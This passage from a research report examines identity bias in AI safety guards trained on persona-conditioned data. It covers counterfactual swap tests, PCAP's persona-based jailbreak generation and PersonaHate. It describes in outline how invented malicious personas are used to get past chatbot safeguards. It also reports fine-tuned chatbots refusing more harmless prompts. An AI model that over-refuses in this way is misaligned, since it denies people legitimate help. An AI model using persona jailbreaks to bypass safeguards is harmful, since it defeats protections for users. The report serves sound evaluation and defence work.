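The same flip rate can therefore mean different things for different prompts. If a guard scores a set of prompts as clearly safe, even a 2% flip rate after an identity swap would be unusual. For prompts near the threshold, a 30% flip rate might be no higher than the guard's usual rate after rewording.

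Pinneri and Louizos's figures can't be used directly as a baseline for identity swaps. The guards judged a chatbot's answers rather than users' prompts. The researchers also counted an answer if any of its rewordings changed the label, which raises the rate. If each of ten rewordings independently had a 5% chance of changing the label, about 40% of answers would count. Some rewordings also changed the meaning. In one example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard 3's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90.

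Commercial services are also sensitive to wording. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) tested four moderation classifiers and found that small rewordings changed the labels all four assigned. OpenAI's classifier was the most affected.

An evaluator therefore needs a control edit, which changes the wording without changing the identity or the meaning. When Yang and colleagues swapped patients' genders in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed 14.1% when they reworded a single sentence instead, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without the control, the 14.9% could be mistaken for gender bias.

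The control edit should change about as much of the text as the identity swap does. On one medical question, Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate was 6% when rewording changed 5% of the text and 14% when it changed 60%. Comparing a one-word swap with a complete rewrite would therefore hide a real reaction to identity.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly isn't a sufficient control. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, 14 of 24 edits had a larger effect than the model's random variation, but 12 of those 14 had effects indistinguishable from those of rewording.

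If a speaker swap changes a guard's label on 12% of harmless prompts and a control edit of the same size changes it on 9%, only about three percentage points can be attributed to identity. The evaluator must still check that this difference is not due to chance. Comparing the scores within each pair is usually more sensitive than comparing flip rates, because it also detects changes that don't cross the threshold.

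This comparison can be too strict if the control edits accidentally change the meaning, as some of Pinneri and Louizos's did. Yang and colleagues also used small medical data sets. They found no effect of gender in one with only 100 cases, but that doesn't prove gender had no effect on the models' outputs.

### Which swaps are fair?

A swap is useful only if both versions should get the same label. Garg and colleagues contrast "That's so gay" with "That's so straight". Only the first uses an identity as an insult, so a toxicity classifier doesn't have to score them equally. "Black power" and "white power" are another bad pair.

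Ignoring this problem can make a classifier worse. Garg and colleagues trained one classifier to give swapped versions nearly equal scores. It missed 83 toxic comments about identity that the original classifier had caught, 27 of which had at least one unfair swap of this kind. The researchers recommend focusing on harmless comments, where unfair swaps should be less common.

Slurs cause a similar difficulty. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) left toxic comments out of their test, since many were toxic only because of a slur. Replacing the slur would have made these comments harmless, so a change of label would have been correct.

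Swapping one group for another sometimes takes more than one edit. Replacing only "Christians" with "Jewish people" in "Christians go to church" produces an odd sentence, and a guard might react to the oddness. Stereotypes are also specific to particular groups, so changing the group's name can turn a familiar insult into nonsense.

Fryer and colleagues tried to solve this by having a language model rewrite real comments with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". In one case, it replaced "transgender" with "left-handed" in a comment about how people are born. The researchers then checked whether each rewrite was fluent, removed the reference to the identity, deserved the same label and stayed close enough to the original.

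For comments about Islam, 62.3% of the model's rewrites passed, compared with 84.5% of replacements from a word list and 33.0% of simple deletions. Model rewrites and word-list replacements did about equally well on comments about Jewish, transgender, and lesbian, gay, bisexual or queer people, but at most around half passed. Model-written swaps therefore still need human checks.

Using the word list to replace Islam with Christianity lowered Perspective API's toxicity score by an average of 0.08, while the language model's rewrites, which could remove religion altogether, lowered it by 0.15. Fryer and colleagues suggest that the classifier may treat any mention of religion as a sign of toxicity. Replacing one religion with another would partly hide this effect.

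Swapping a speaker's name is a small edit, but it can change the speaker's apparent race, age and social class as well as gender. Young and Matthews chose replacement names from the patient's own racial group so that a gender swap would not also change the apparent race. They then separated the effects of names from those of gender words. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured men even when only the gender word changed, while Gemini-3-Flash did so only when the name changed too.

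"Single mother" and "married father" are a poor pair to compare because they differ in both gender and marital status. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which examines language models that answer surveys as invented people, recommends testing each trait separately.

Sometimes the identity should affect the answer, as with the 13-year-old who asks where to buy beer. Young and Matthews excluded pregnancy cases and other conditions specific to one sex for the same reason. Someone has to judge whether the identity should matter for each request, since a flip rate counts both prejudice and sensible uses of context.

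### Finding shortcuts that nobody suspected

Swaps can test only the identity markers that an evaluator thinks to include. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a way to find others. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that detects the pattern in a text. The researchers keep the patterns that are associated with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. A second model then edits each pattern out of some texts while trying to preserve their meaning, and the researchers measure how the classifier's score changes.

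They tried this on a large collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Six of the ten patterns they selected contained identity terms, such as words for religions or racial groups. Removing these patterns lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 percentage points in BERT, a small pretrained language model they had trained on the comments.

Those figures are upper limits for each pattern, because the edits often removed several patterns at once. The search also missed the terms "male" and "female", so it could overlook a gender shortcut in persona data. It can't find most differences in style either, because a short program can't easily recognise them.

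The largest effect, 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot". A toxicity classifier has good reason to react to insults, so the edits can show that it uses a pattern but not that using the pattern is a mistake.

The classifier still needs to be tested, because an imbalance in the data may not affect it. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, BERT relied on nine of ten suspicious patterns and RoBERTa on only six. RoBERTa ignored one pattern even though the odds of the "contradiction" label were about eight times as high when that pattern was present.

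### Retraining the classifier

If a guard reacts more to "single mother" than to a control edit, the cause could still be pretraining. The developer should therefore run the same swap test on two guards, one trained on attacks with personas and one on the same attacks without them.

Suppose the persona-trained guard changes its label on 12% of speaker swaps and 9% of control edits, while the plainly trained guard changes its label on 6% and 5%. Subtracting the control rate from the swap rate leaves three percentage points due to identity for the first guard and one for the second, so persona training would account for about two points. Comparing only the swap rates would give six points, which exaggerates the effect because the persona-trained guard is also more sensitive to ordinary rewording.

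The developer should repeat the training several times, since random differences between runs can affect results for groups more than overall accuracy. With one simple method for choosing suspicious words, Ravuru and Srivastava's results for the worst-served group had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points across three runs, compared with 1.0 point for average accuracy. A two-point effect measured from a single pair of guards could therefore easily be noise.

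Retraining also has to change as little as possible apart from the personas. Adding personas makes prompts longer and may make the harmful request more or less clear, which would mix the effects of length and clarity with the effect of identity. To avoid this, the developer can add neutral details to the plain attacks, then check that both versions still ask for the same thing.

### A test for persona-trained guards

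A suitable test set needs harmless prompts with and without self-descriptions, and swaps of both the speaker and the target. Existing audits use parts of this design. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) puts a short self-description before an unchanged task and varies the speaker's age, gender and nationality. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a medical audit, compares six identity prefixes with no prefix.

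A test of persona-trained guards could put each harmless request after several different opening sentences. In the table, every version ends with the same question, such as which cleaning products the writer should never mix.

| Versions to compare | What a consistent difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| No opening sentence; "It's been raining all day." | A reaction to extra text |
| "It's been raining all day."; "I'm a keen gardener." | A reaction to self-description |
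| "I'm a keen gardener."; "I'm a single mother." | A reaction to demographic or family details |
| "I'm a single mother."; "I'm a single father." | A reaction to the speaker's gender |
| "My neighbour is a single mother."; "My neighbour is a single father." | A reaction to the target's gender |

Comparing only the two parent prompts would not show whether the classifier reacts to longer prompts or to self-description in general, so the test also needs the prompts about the rain and the gardener.

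The test should describe each identity in several ways, since a guard may react to an unusual phrase rather than to the identity. Some phrasings should come from the persona training data and others from people who never saw it. The test should also include looser self-descriptions, such as "Judaism is my heritage and my identity", a line from a harmless prompt that a chatbot refused in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit.

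The requests should range from packed lunches to sensitive but harmless subjects, such as medication and child custody. Guards probably classify the sensitive requests with less confidence, so a small change in score could affect the user. The test also needs harmful requests with the same opening sentences, because a guard that gave every text a score of 0.2 would have a perfect counterfactual gap of zero but catch no harmful requests.

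## What happened when detectors were trained on persona-conditioned data?

No one appears to have published an experiment that trained the same detector on attacks with and without personas and then tested it for identity bias. Two teams trained models on persona-conditioned text in 2026, and both reported large gains in detection. One team's models also refused more harmless prompts after training, but the team did not check whether the extra refusals mainly affected people who describe themselves in their prompts.

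### PCAP's training data

In PCAP, the red-teaming method of Morasso and colleagues, a language model invents characters in pairs. The two characters share some background attributes, but one is meant to have questionable morals. Each gets a detailed biography, including a job and a country of birth. Morasso and colleagues then discard the harmless character and have another model write attacks as the malicious one.

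The discarded harmless character would have made a useful control. The paper's example of a malicious character is a divorced 60-year-old transport manager from Peru who once smuggled antiquities. His harmless counterpart might have been another Peruvian transport manager who asked about freight schedules. Including such questions in the training data would probably have made a model less likely to link the job or the country with harm.

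Personal details from the personas did appear in the attack prompts. Morasso and colleagues told the attack-writing model to draw on the persona's life and to match its English to the persona's education. In early experiments, many prompts opened by stating the persona's job and a hobby, which led a model that sorted prompts by attack style to wrongly label about 20–25% of them as role-play. Repeated phrasing like this could make a persona marker easy for a detector to learn.

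The final training set contains 300 successful attacks, six for each of 50 harmful goals. The paper doesn't break them down by the personas' gender, age or country, and the metadata it describes covers only each prompt's goal and attack style. According to the style tags, 68 of the 300 prompts use slang, dialects or less common languages, and 61 use deliberate misspellings. This could be a problem because the set has no harmless examples, so non-standard English appears only in text that the model learns to refuse. Earlier toxicity classifiers made many of their mistakes on African American English, so the non-standard English might matter more than the job titles.

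### What the chatbots learned

Morasso and colleagues fine-tuned three chatbots on the 300 prompts by training adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. The goal was for each chatbot to answer an attack with a refusal naming the harmful goal and the attack style. They counted refusals as detections, so the "detectors" are the chatbots themselves, not separate guard models.

Training without harmless examples is an extreme case. It leaves no way to calculate a likelihood ratio like the one in the earlier worked example, and a chatbot that refused everything would have fitted the training data. The chatbots did have to use the content of the request to name its goal in the refusal, but the opening words, "I cannot reply", were correct for every training prompt.

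The test used 400 harmless prompts from Dolly, a public collection of instructions, and 400 attacks from HarmBench, a standard set for testing chatbots' defences. The table compares each chatbot before training and after the final training step.

| Chatbot | Attacks refused, before | Attacks refused, after | Harmless prompts refused, before | Harmless prompts refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
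| Granite 3.3 8B | 146 | 396 | 8 | 34 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 104 | 396 | 6 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 107 | 346 | 1 | 2 |

The paper's abstract describes the false positives as minimal, which is fair for Llama, but Granite's false positive rate rose from 2% to 8.5% and Qwen's from 1.5% to 5.8%. The text also overstates Llama's improvement. It reports a recall (the share of attacks refused) of 0.96 to 1.00 for all three chatbots, but Llama's 346 refusals give a recall of about 0.86.

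Longer training increased false positives for Granite and Qwen without improving detection. Granite refused 26 harmless prompts after 1,000 steps and 34 after 2,500, while the number of attacks it refused fell from 397 to 396. Qwen's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 17 at step 100 to 23 at step 2,500. Llama's detection improved slightly, from 338 refused attacks after 500 steps to 346 after 2,500, while the number of harmless prompts it refused rose from none to two. With only 300 examples, training for 2,500 steps repeated the same prompts dozens of times, which gives a model many opportunities to learn their incidental features.

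Llama may have made fewer mistakes because it learned less. When Morasso and colleagues ran PCAP again on the trained chatbots, it still found a working attack on Llama for at least 97% of the harmful goals, whichever model wrote the attacks. Depending on that model, the figure fell from 100% to 34–76% against Granite and from 49–91% to 8–31% against Qwen. The two chatbots that became better at resisting persona attacks also refused noticeably more harmless prompts, though with only three chatbots this could be a coincidence.

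After training, the chatbots refused far more of the HarmBench attacks, which were human jailbreaks rather than PCAP's output. This counts against the idea that they learned only to refuse personas, since they must have learned something that carries over to attacks without PCAP's invented biographies. They could still have also learned a persona shortcut.

Morasso and colleagues attribute the extra false positives to training only on harmful examples. They warn developers to use balanced data and human review before deploying such a system.

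### Why the Dolly test could miss a shortcut

A test can reveal a persona shortcut only if some of its harmless prompts contain self-descriptions. There seems to be no published count of how many Dolly prompts do. *SafeThinker* (2026), which used Dolly to train a different safety classifier, describes it as about 15,000 human-written instructions for tasks such as brainstorming, classification and summarisation. People rarely need to mention their age or family for such tasks, so self-descriptions are probably uncommon.

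If eight of the 400 test prompts contained a self-description and training made Granite refuse half of those eight, that would account for four of its 26 additional refusals, and nobody could tell from the total. If none of the prompts contain a self-description, a chatbot could refuse every question from a self-described single mother without adding an error to the table. Reading the 34 refused prompts would help, but the paper does not list them.

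Adding Dolly prompts to the training data would be an easy way to follow the advice about balance. *SafeThinker* did something similar to limit false positives, combining 3,000 prompts from Dolly and 3,000 from another general collection with 4,950 harmful queries, which came from an existing data set rather than from personas. If a developer combined PCAP's 300 attacks with 300 Dolly prompts, the two labels would be balanced, but nearly all the prompts that open with a job and a hobby would be harmful. The overall false positive rate would probably fall, but the classifier could still learn a stronger link between self-description and harm, because the training data would now include harmless prompts that mostly lack such an opening.

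The experiment also didn't include chatbots trained on the same kind of attacks without personas. Morasso and colleagues had most of what they needed for that comparison, since they ran their attack search with and without personas to measure how much personas help an attacker. They found more successful prompts per goal with personas, so collecting 300 without them would have taken more runs.

### How PersonaHate balanced its data

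*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on a much larger set of persona-conditioned text that included harmless examples. It studied hate speech rather than harmful requests to a chatbot, so its results mostly concern target identity.

The researchers used 2,285 personas. GPT-4o produced 1,285 of them by describing the person likely to have written each of a set of long, hostile posts from the politically incorrect board of the online forum 4chan. The other 1,000 were ordinary personas from a public collection called PersonaHub. Eight language models then wrote short monologues expressing each persona's positive or negative views of 34 target groups. After the researchers removed refusals and unusable output, 791,283 texts remained.

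Six models classified each text, and the researchers labelled it hateful if at least four classified it as hateful. Only 13.9% of the texts met that standard. Because the label depended on the text, not on the persona or on whether the prompt had asked for a negative view, hostile and pleasant personas could each produce both hateful and harmless examples. PCAP's data has no such overlap because it contains no harmless text.

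The judges could still introduce their own biases. They included OpenAI's moderation classifier and Llama Guard 3, which both made mistakes on text about identity in the audits described earlier. When Zhang and colleagues tried the four-vote rule on posts with human labels, about a quarter of the posts it marked as hateful had non-hateful human labels. On 400 of the new texts, the rule's label matched the majority label from three human annotators 87% of the time. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the disagreements were more common for some groups than for others.

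The share of texts that were hateful ranged from 27.0% for texts about Jews to 3.5% for texts about atheists. Without correction, texts about Jews would have been 2.3 times as common among the hateful examples as among the harmless ones, and texts about atheists 0.22 times as common. Zhang and colleagues removed this imbalance by taking up to 1,000 hateful texts per group and an equal number of harmless ones, so the target group alone no longer predicts the label. Only heterosexual people and atheists had fewer than 1,000 hateful texts. The resulting training set has 67,452 examples.

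### Did the detectors improve for every group?

Zhang and colleagues mainly report F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are hateful. A score of 100% would mean no errors. Llama-3.1-8B's average score over four test sets rose from 70.7% to 78.4% after training on PersonaHate. DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller language model with no previous hate-speech training, reached 77.5%.

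The gains varied more than these averages suggest. After further training on PersonaHate, four existing hate-speech detectors all improved on HateBenchSet, the only machine-written test set, by 4 to 11 percentage points. On the other three test sets, which contain posts by people, the changes ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 5. The detectors may have learned partly how language models write hate speech, which would fit the earlier suggestion that stock phrasing can be an easier signal than identity.

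The paper gives scores by target group for one trained detector, a version of Qwen with only half a billion parameters. The researchers picked 12 groups on which it had done badly before training. Its average F1 on these groups was 28.1% before training, 55.6% after training on about 2,000 texts about each group, and 79.9% after training on the full set. After full training, the scores still ranged from 67.1% for Asian people and 68.0% for gay people to 87.9% for immigrants.

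Zhang and colleagues interpret the full set's advantage as evidence that examples about one group help with others. But the full set was also more than 30 times as large, so the advantage could come from quantity rather than variety. In a better test, the researchers kept the training set at 10,000 texts. Going from five target groups to 34 raised DeBERTa-v3's average score from 72.4% to 74.7%, and going from one text-writing model to eight raised it to 76.4%. Variety seems to help, but in these experiments the researchers varied the target groups and the models, not whether personas were used.

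They did compare persona prompts with direct ones before training, and found that personas made the texts more varied. Among the commercial models, GPT-4o-mini refused 96.2% of direct requests, and the Claude and Gemini models refused all of them. It would have been hard to build a persona-free training set with those models, but the open models generally refused less and might have been able to produce one.

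### Llama Guard 3's scores by group

Zhang and colleagues argue that existing detectors need better data partly because their performance varies by target group. They tested Llama Guard 3, which had not been trained on PersonaHate, on the 7,838 texts in HateBenchSet.

| Category of target | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 94.7% | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Immigration or national origin | 93.4% | 82.7% | 87.8% |
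| Disability | 89.4% | 81.2% | 85.1% |
| Gender | 92.4% | 77.3% | 84.2% |
| Race | 87.7% | 79.5% | 83.4% |
| Sexuality | 84.4% | 73.0% | 78.3% |

The gaps between individual groups were larger. Llama Guard 3 scored 92.8% on texts about Christians, 73.8% on texts about men and 63.5% on texts about straight people.

Recall shows that Llama Guard 3 missed more of the hateful text about sexuality (27%) than about religion (15%). The F1 scores are harder to interpret than recall because they also depend on how much of the text about each group is hateful. For example, imagine a detector that catches 80% of hateful texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, whatever the group. If half the texts about a group are hateful, its F1 score for that group is 86%. If only a tenth are, the score is 71%.

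This could explain some of the low score for straight people. In PersonaHate's own corpus, only 3.6% of the texts about heterosexual people were hateful, and HateBenchSet may have similarly few. For the same reason, the precision figures can't replace false positive rates, which would show whether harmless text about a group gets flagged too often. The paper doesn't report false positive rates by group for either Llama Guard 3 or the detectors trained on PersonaHate.

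### Balanced targets, unbalanced speakers

PersonaHate balances its data by the groups the texts are about, not by the personas who wrote them. According to the paper, 21.3% of the texts by 4chan-derived personas were hateful, versus 6.8% of those by PersonaHub personas. If each persona contributed the same number of texts and the researchers then sampled at random within each target group and label, about 80% of the hateful training examples would come from 4chan-derived personas, but only about 52% of the harmless ones. The type of persona would therefore still correlate with the label, even in a training set balanced for every target group.

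That clue isn't necessarily demographic. The paper's examples of 4chan-derived personas mostly describe attitudes and ways of talking, such as sarcasm about the political left, and a hostile tone is some evidence of hate speech. The PersonaHub personas include more occupations, backgrounds and interests. A detector might therefore learn that ordinary biographical details are a sign of harmless text, which is the opposite of the shortcut this report is about. It could then miss hateful remarks from someone who sounds like a friendly nurse.

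The 21.3% and 6.8% figures need caution because they conflict with another figure in the paper. They supposedly describe texts by GPT-4o-mini, but elsewhere the paper gives that model's overall hate rate as 3.6%. Any average of the two percentages has to fall between them, so the three figures can't all describe the same texts with the same labels.

The paper offers no explanation, but at least two are plausible. Weighted by the number of personas, the two rates average about 15%, close to the 13.9% for all eight models together, so they may describe the whole corpus and carry the wrong caption. They may instead come from an earlier version of the data. One passage mentions three judges instead of six, and one table lists 77,690 prompts, exactly half the number that each model received. The total would be half if the researchers had asked for only one kind of view, perhaps the negative one.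 One would expect more hateful text from the 4chan-derived personas, but the size of the imbalance in the final training set remains uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues could check this fairly easily because they stored the persona and its source with each text. They could count how often each source, stated job or stated nationality appears with each label in the 67,452 examples. PCAP's published description does not include enough information for the same count.

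### Related experiments

Lee and colleagues compared harmful comments written with and without personas, but they did not train a detector on either kind. They also tested the two parts of a persona, a biography and a harmful strategy, separately. Each part made the comments more varied, and using both raised the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 70B's comments from 4,044 to 6,776 words. They then tested four existing detectors on the persona comments. In the main version of the test, the detectors caught an average of 13.5% of these comments, compared with 24.2% and 28.7% for two older collections of trolling comments.

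That test contained only harmful comments, so it could not produce a false positive. Lee and colleagues had some personas write harmless comments, but only to check whether human raters could distinguish them from the harmful ones. Running the detectors on a larger set of such harmless comments would have been a simple way to test for bias against the personas.

Their examples also show that a persona can influence a comment without leaving an identity marker. In one example, the persona is a military history enthusiast from the American Midwest, and the comment compares Korean pop stars' usernames to the names of North Korean hackers. The comment reflects the persona's interest in military matters but doesn't reveal their home region. A detector trained on comments like this might have few demographic details to learn from.

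Martin and Roger built their persona training data in a way that should have prevented most of the imbalance. They had a language model invent ten one-sentence personas, each of whom could plausibly make either harmful or legitimate requests. They combined every persona with 100 scenarios that a classifier should block and 100 that it should allow, and asked for 15 conversations per combination. At this stage they used a model without the usual tendency to refuse, so refusals were less likely to remove one kind of example. Each persona should therefore appear about equally often with each label.

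However, ten short personas provide little demographic variety, and the experiment tested whether training on some tasks helps with others. Martin and Roger did not train a second classifier on conversations without personas or test for identity bias. The design of their data avoids an obvious source of the shortcut, but the experiment doesn't show whether the resulting classifier was free of it.

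### How a shortcut would look in these tests

Some of the tests would have made a demographic shortcut look like an improvement. The table shows the likely effect on each result if a detector had learned to give higher harm scores to anyone who sounds like one of the attack personas.

| Test | What it measured | Likely effect of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Morasso and colleagues' Dolly prompts | Refusals of ordinary instructions | Little change, unless the prompts contain self-descriptions |
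| Morasso and colleagues' second round of PCAP attacks | Harmful goals for which an attack still works | Apparently better resistance |
| Zhang and colleagues' test sets | Errors on hateful and harmless text, sometimes by target group | Errors caused by the speaker counted under the target |
| Lee and colleagues' persona comments | Share of harmful comments caught | Apparently better detection |

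The second round of PCAP attacks is the most worrying case because the new attacks came from the same persona-writing process as the training data. A chatbot that had learned to refuse people with elaborate biographies would therefore have resisted more of them. When Granite both wrote the attacks and defended against them, the share of goals with a working attack fell from 100% to 33.7%. Some of that drop could come from recognising harmful requests and some from reacting to the personas. Harmless questions from the same characters would have helped to separate the two effects. PCAP had already generated a set of harmless characters who could have asked such questions, but discarded them.

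## Does adding harmless prompts from the same personas remove the shortcut?

Harmless prompts from the same personas should weaken a demographic shortcut, but only if the developer balances the right numbers. A training set can be "balanced" in at least three ways, two of which can still teach a classifier that personal details are signs of harm. The third avoids this but can still leave other differences between the harmful and harmless prompts.

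### Three kinds of balance

Suppose a developer wants 600 harmful and 600 harmless prompts, with women and men equally represented. The table shows three ways to do this. The last two columns show how much each marker would add to the log-odds of harm under naive Bayes, after adding one to every count.

| What the developer balances | Women: harmful / harmless | Men: harmful / harmless | Effect of a woman's marker | Effect of a man's marker |
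|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups among the attacks | 300 / 0 | 300 / 0 | +5.71 | +5.71 |
| Total use of personas | 400 / 200 | 200 / 400 | +0.69 | −0.69 |
| Labels within each group | 300 / 300 | 300 / 300 | 0 | 0 |

In the first data set, the 600 harmless prompts have no personas. The data gives the classifier no basis for treating women and men differently, but the classifier can learn that any persona signals harm. Swapping one identity for another would not reveal this kind of shortcut.

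In the second, each label has 600 persona prompts, so the presence of a persona doesn't predict harm, but the persona's gender does. A harmless request with log-odds of −0.5 rises to 0.19 (a probability of 0.55) with a woman's marker and falls to −1.19 (0.23) with a man's. At a probability threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags only the version with the woman's marker.

Only the third kind, within-group label balance, removes both effects, but it is easy to undo by accident. Suppose the developer later adds 600 harmless prompts without personas, perhaps to reduce false positives. Women and men each still have 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, but every prompt without a persona is now harmless, so a persona marker has a likelihood ratio of 2 and again predicts harm. The developer should therefore treat "no persona" as another group and give it equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

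The balance also has to cover the right role: Zhang and colleagues balanced labels by target group but not by speaker persona.

A developer with 400 attacks and 200 harmless prompts from women could balance them by adding 200 harmless prompts or discarding 200 attacks. Adding is probably better. *When More is Less* (2023) tested balancing on medical data from pairs of hospitals and found that it often helped, but not always. Balancing helped more consistently when the researchers kept the training set the same size, which suggests that discarding data was part of the reason it sometimes didn't help.

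Adding too much harmless text could make the classifier miss attacks. *InjecGuard* (2024) describes training a guard against prompt attacks with added harmless sentences containing words that trigger false alarms. The paper argues that choosing the wrong word does little damage, because if "book" isn't really a trigger, for example, the extra sentence is just another harmless example. That seems reasonable for a few sentences, but hundreds of harmless prompts from nurses, with no attacks from nurses, would teach the classifier that nurses are safe. An attacker who claimed to be a nurse would then be more likely to get through.

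### ToxiGen's balanced statements

*TOXIGEN* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to balance toxic and harmless text in machine-written data, though by the group the text was about rather than by the writer's persona. The team had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them toxic. They wanted to avoid the skew in earlier datasets, including one where more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people were toxic.

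For each group, the researchers collected one set of harmless example sentences from blogs and news articles and one set of toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. They expanded each set by having GPT-3 write more sentences and keeping the best. To produce a new statement, they showed GPT-3 five random examples from one set and had it continue the list. For about 5% of the statements, they also used ALICE, which steers GPT-3 toward sentences that an existing toxicity classifier is likely to get wrong.

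The resulting toxic and harmless counts are close to even. The largest imbalance is for LGBTQ+ people, with 10,695 toxic statements and 11,596 harmless ones, which would shift the log-odds of toxicity by only about −0.08.

Hartvigsen and colleagues then fine-tuned two existing toxicity classifiers on samples of this data. The table shows each classifier's ranking accuracy (AUC) before and after fine-tuning, where 0.5 is chance.

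| Test set | HateBERT | ToxDectRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames (human-written) | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.65 → 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (human-written) | 0.60 → 0.67 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| DynaHate (human-written) | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.49 → 0.54 |
| ToxiGen's own test set | 0.57 → 0.96 | 0.57 → 0.93 |

Both classifiers improved on every test set, but by far the most on ToxiGen's own. These results don't show that balancing the data removed a shortcut, because the researchers did not train a classifier on an unbalanced version or report false positive rates for harmless statements about each group. The gains could have come mostly from better detection of subtle insults, since 98% of ToxiGen's statements contain no profanity or slurs.

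According to *ToxSyn-PT* (2025), existing Portuguese data sets label hostile mentions of protected groups but omit harmless mentions, whether neutral or supportive. This is the imbalance shown in the first row of the table of three kinds of balance.

### Equal numbers for each target

Casula and Tonelli (2024) came closer to testing balance itself in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*. They started with 1,000 human-labelled social media posts and tried to add 30,000 machine-written ones, half hateful and half harmless. In some versions, they requested equal numbers of posts for each of seven targets, such as religion and disability, while in others they did not specify a target.

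They compared these additions with EDA, a much simpler method that alters copies of the original posts by replacing, inserting, swapping or deleting words. EDA alone beat machine-written posts alone on six of the seven targets, so they also tried an even mix of the two. The table gives F1 scores for hateful posts, averaged over five runs. The last two columns use posts written by a fine-tuned T5, a small language model.

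| Target | Original posts only | EDA | EDA and T5, no target specified | EDA and T5, equal targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63.5% | 68.7% | 69.6% | 69.5% |
| Race | 69.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.8% |
| Origin | 49.7% | 58.2% | 58.9% | 59.6% |
| Sexuality | 75.6% | 80.6% | 81.0% | 81.5% |
| Religion | 48.5% | 60.1% | 61.0% | 62.8% |
| Disability | 69.8% | 79.9% | 80.0% | 80.8% |
| Age | 54.5% | 58.9% | 61.7% | 58.8% |

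Most of the improvement came from EDA, which was not designed to balance the targets. Specifying equal targets added at most 1.8 percentage points and lowered the score for age by 2.9 points.

One reason may be that equal requests did not produce equal data. Annotators checked a sample of the posts T5 wrote for the last column and found that only 59% were about the requested target. A filter also removed any post whose intended label differed from the label predicted by a classifier trained on the original 1,000 posts. In one version that used another generator, only about 500 of the planned 15,000 hateful posts remained.

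That filter can preserve a shortcut. If the first classifier wrongly flags harmless posts about some group, the filter will discard the posts that would have corrected the error. A developer who used an existing guard to check harmless persona prompts would have the same problem.

Casula and Tonelli also tested the classifiers on HateCheck, a set of test sentences that each mention a specific group. On this test, the EDA-and-T5 classifier with equal targets did worse than EDA alone for all seven groups. Its F1 score for women, for example, was 30.5%, compared with 40.0%. When OPT generated the text instead of T5, specifying targets raised the score for every group by 7 to 16 points. But none of the checked posts that the fine-tuned OPT wrote without a specified target were realistic, so the improvement may come from more realistic posts rather than from balancing the targets.

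F1 scores for hateful posts also can't show how often harmless posts about each group were flagged. Casula and Tonelli acknowledge that machine-written data can make classifiers rely more on identity terms. They hoped that generating harmless posts about each target would counteract this, but did not directly measure whether it did.

### Finding more of the identity terms

Developers can balance only the markers they can find. Dixon and colleagues chose their extra harmless passages using a list of 50 identity terms. In *TIDE*, Klu and Sethi (2023) built a list of 15,123 entries covering race, nationality, ethnicity, religion, gender and sexual orientation, and a tool that finds these terms in text. They then repeated Dixon and colleagues' experiment.

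Using the tool to choose harmless Wikipedia passages made the share of toxic text more even across groups than using the old list. The classifier's ranking accuracy also became more equal across groups, but its overall performance fell. Klu and Sethi got the highest accuracy and the smallest differences between groups by adding copies of existing comments with the identity terms replaced. They tested all these classifiers on template sentences, not real comments.

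Their exact figures by group come from a separate experiment, which trained a classifier to give a comment similar scores with and without its identity terms. The table shows the change in flip rate from the original classifier, in percentage points. A negative number is an improvement.

| Terms removed during training | Overall | Black | Homosexual | Gender identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms from the old list | +0.37 | +0.27 | −0.30 | +0.32 |
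| Terms found by the new tool | +0.08 | −0.09 | −0.74 | 0.00 |

The longer list helped, but the overall flip rate was still slightly higher than before. Persona data would be even harder, because "I've got two kids and no partner" identifies a single mother without using any term on such a list.

### What balanced counts can miss

Even if a persona has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the two sets can differ in other ways. If mothers' attacks are about medication and their harmless prompts are about packed lunches, a classifier could learn to flag a mother's ordinary question about medication. HaloGuard's training data addresses this with harmless "twins" that keep the topic of the harmful prompt.

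Harmless and toxic examples can also differ in style. ToxiGen's harmless examples came from blogs and news while its toxic ones came from forums, so their writing may differ in ways unrelated to toxicity. Toxic statements about women are longer on average than harmless ones (81 characters against 64), but toxic statements about people with mental disabilities are shorter (91 against 108). A classifier could learn a different rule about length for each group.

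Researchers have found a similar limit with image models. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) reports that the models still revealed people's gender after the researchers balanced how often men and women appeared with each label. They suspect that the models used other features of the images, which could not be balanced because nobody had labelled them.

Even with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts for each persona, the shortcut can remain if the attacks are harder to classify. Suppose a dataset has 300 attacks and 300 harmless prompts from female personas, but 200 of the attacks are borderline and only 20 of the harmless prompts are. Attacks then outnumber harmless prompts ten to one among the borderline cases. If borderline prompts without personas are evenly split, the classifier can still learn to treat a borderline request as more likely to be harmful when it comes from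 a woman. Adding easy harmless prompts, such as questions about packed lunches, would do little to correct this because the classifier can label them correctly without using the persona.

Combinations of traits are another gap. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give an example with four short reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, yet every pair of words gives the label away. The same can happen with personas:

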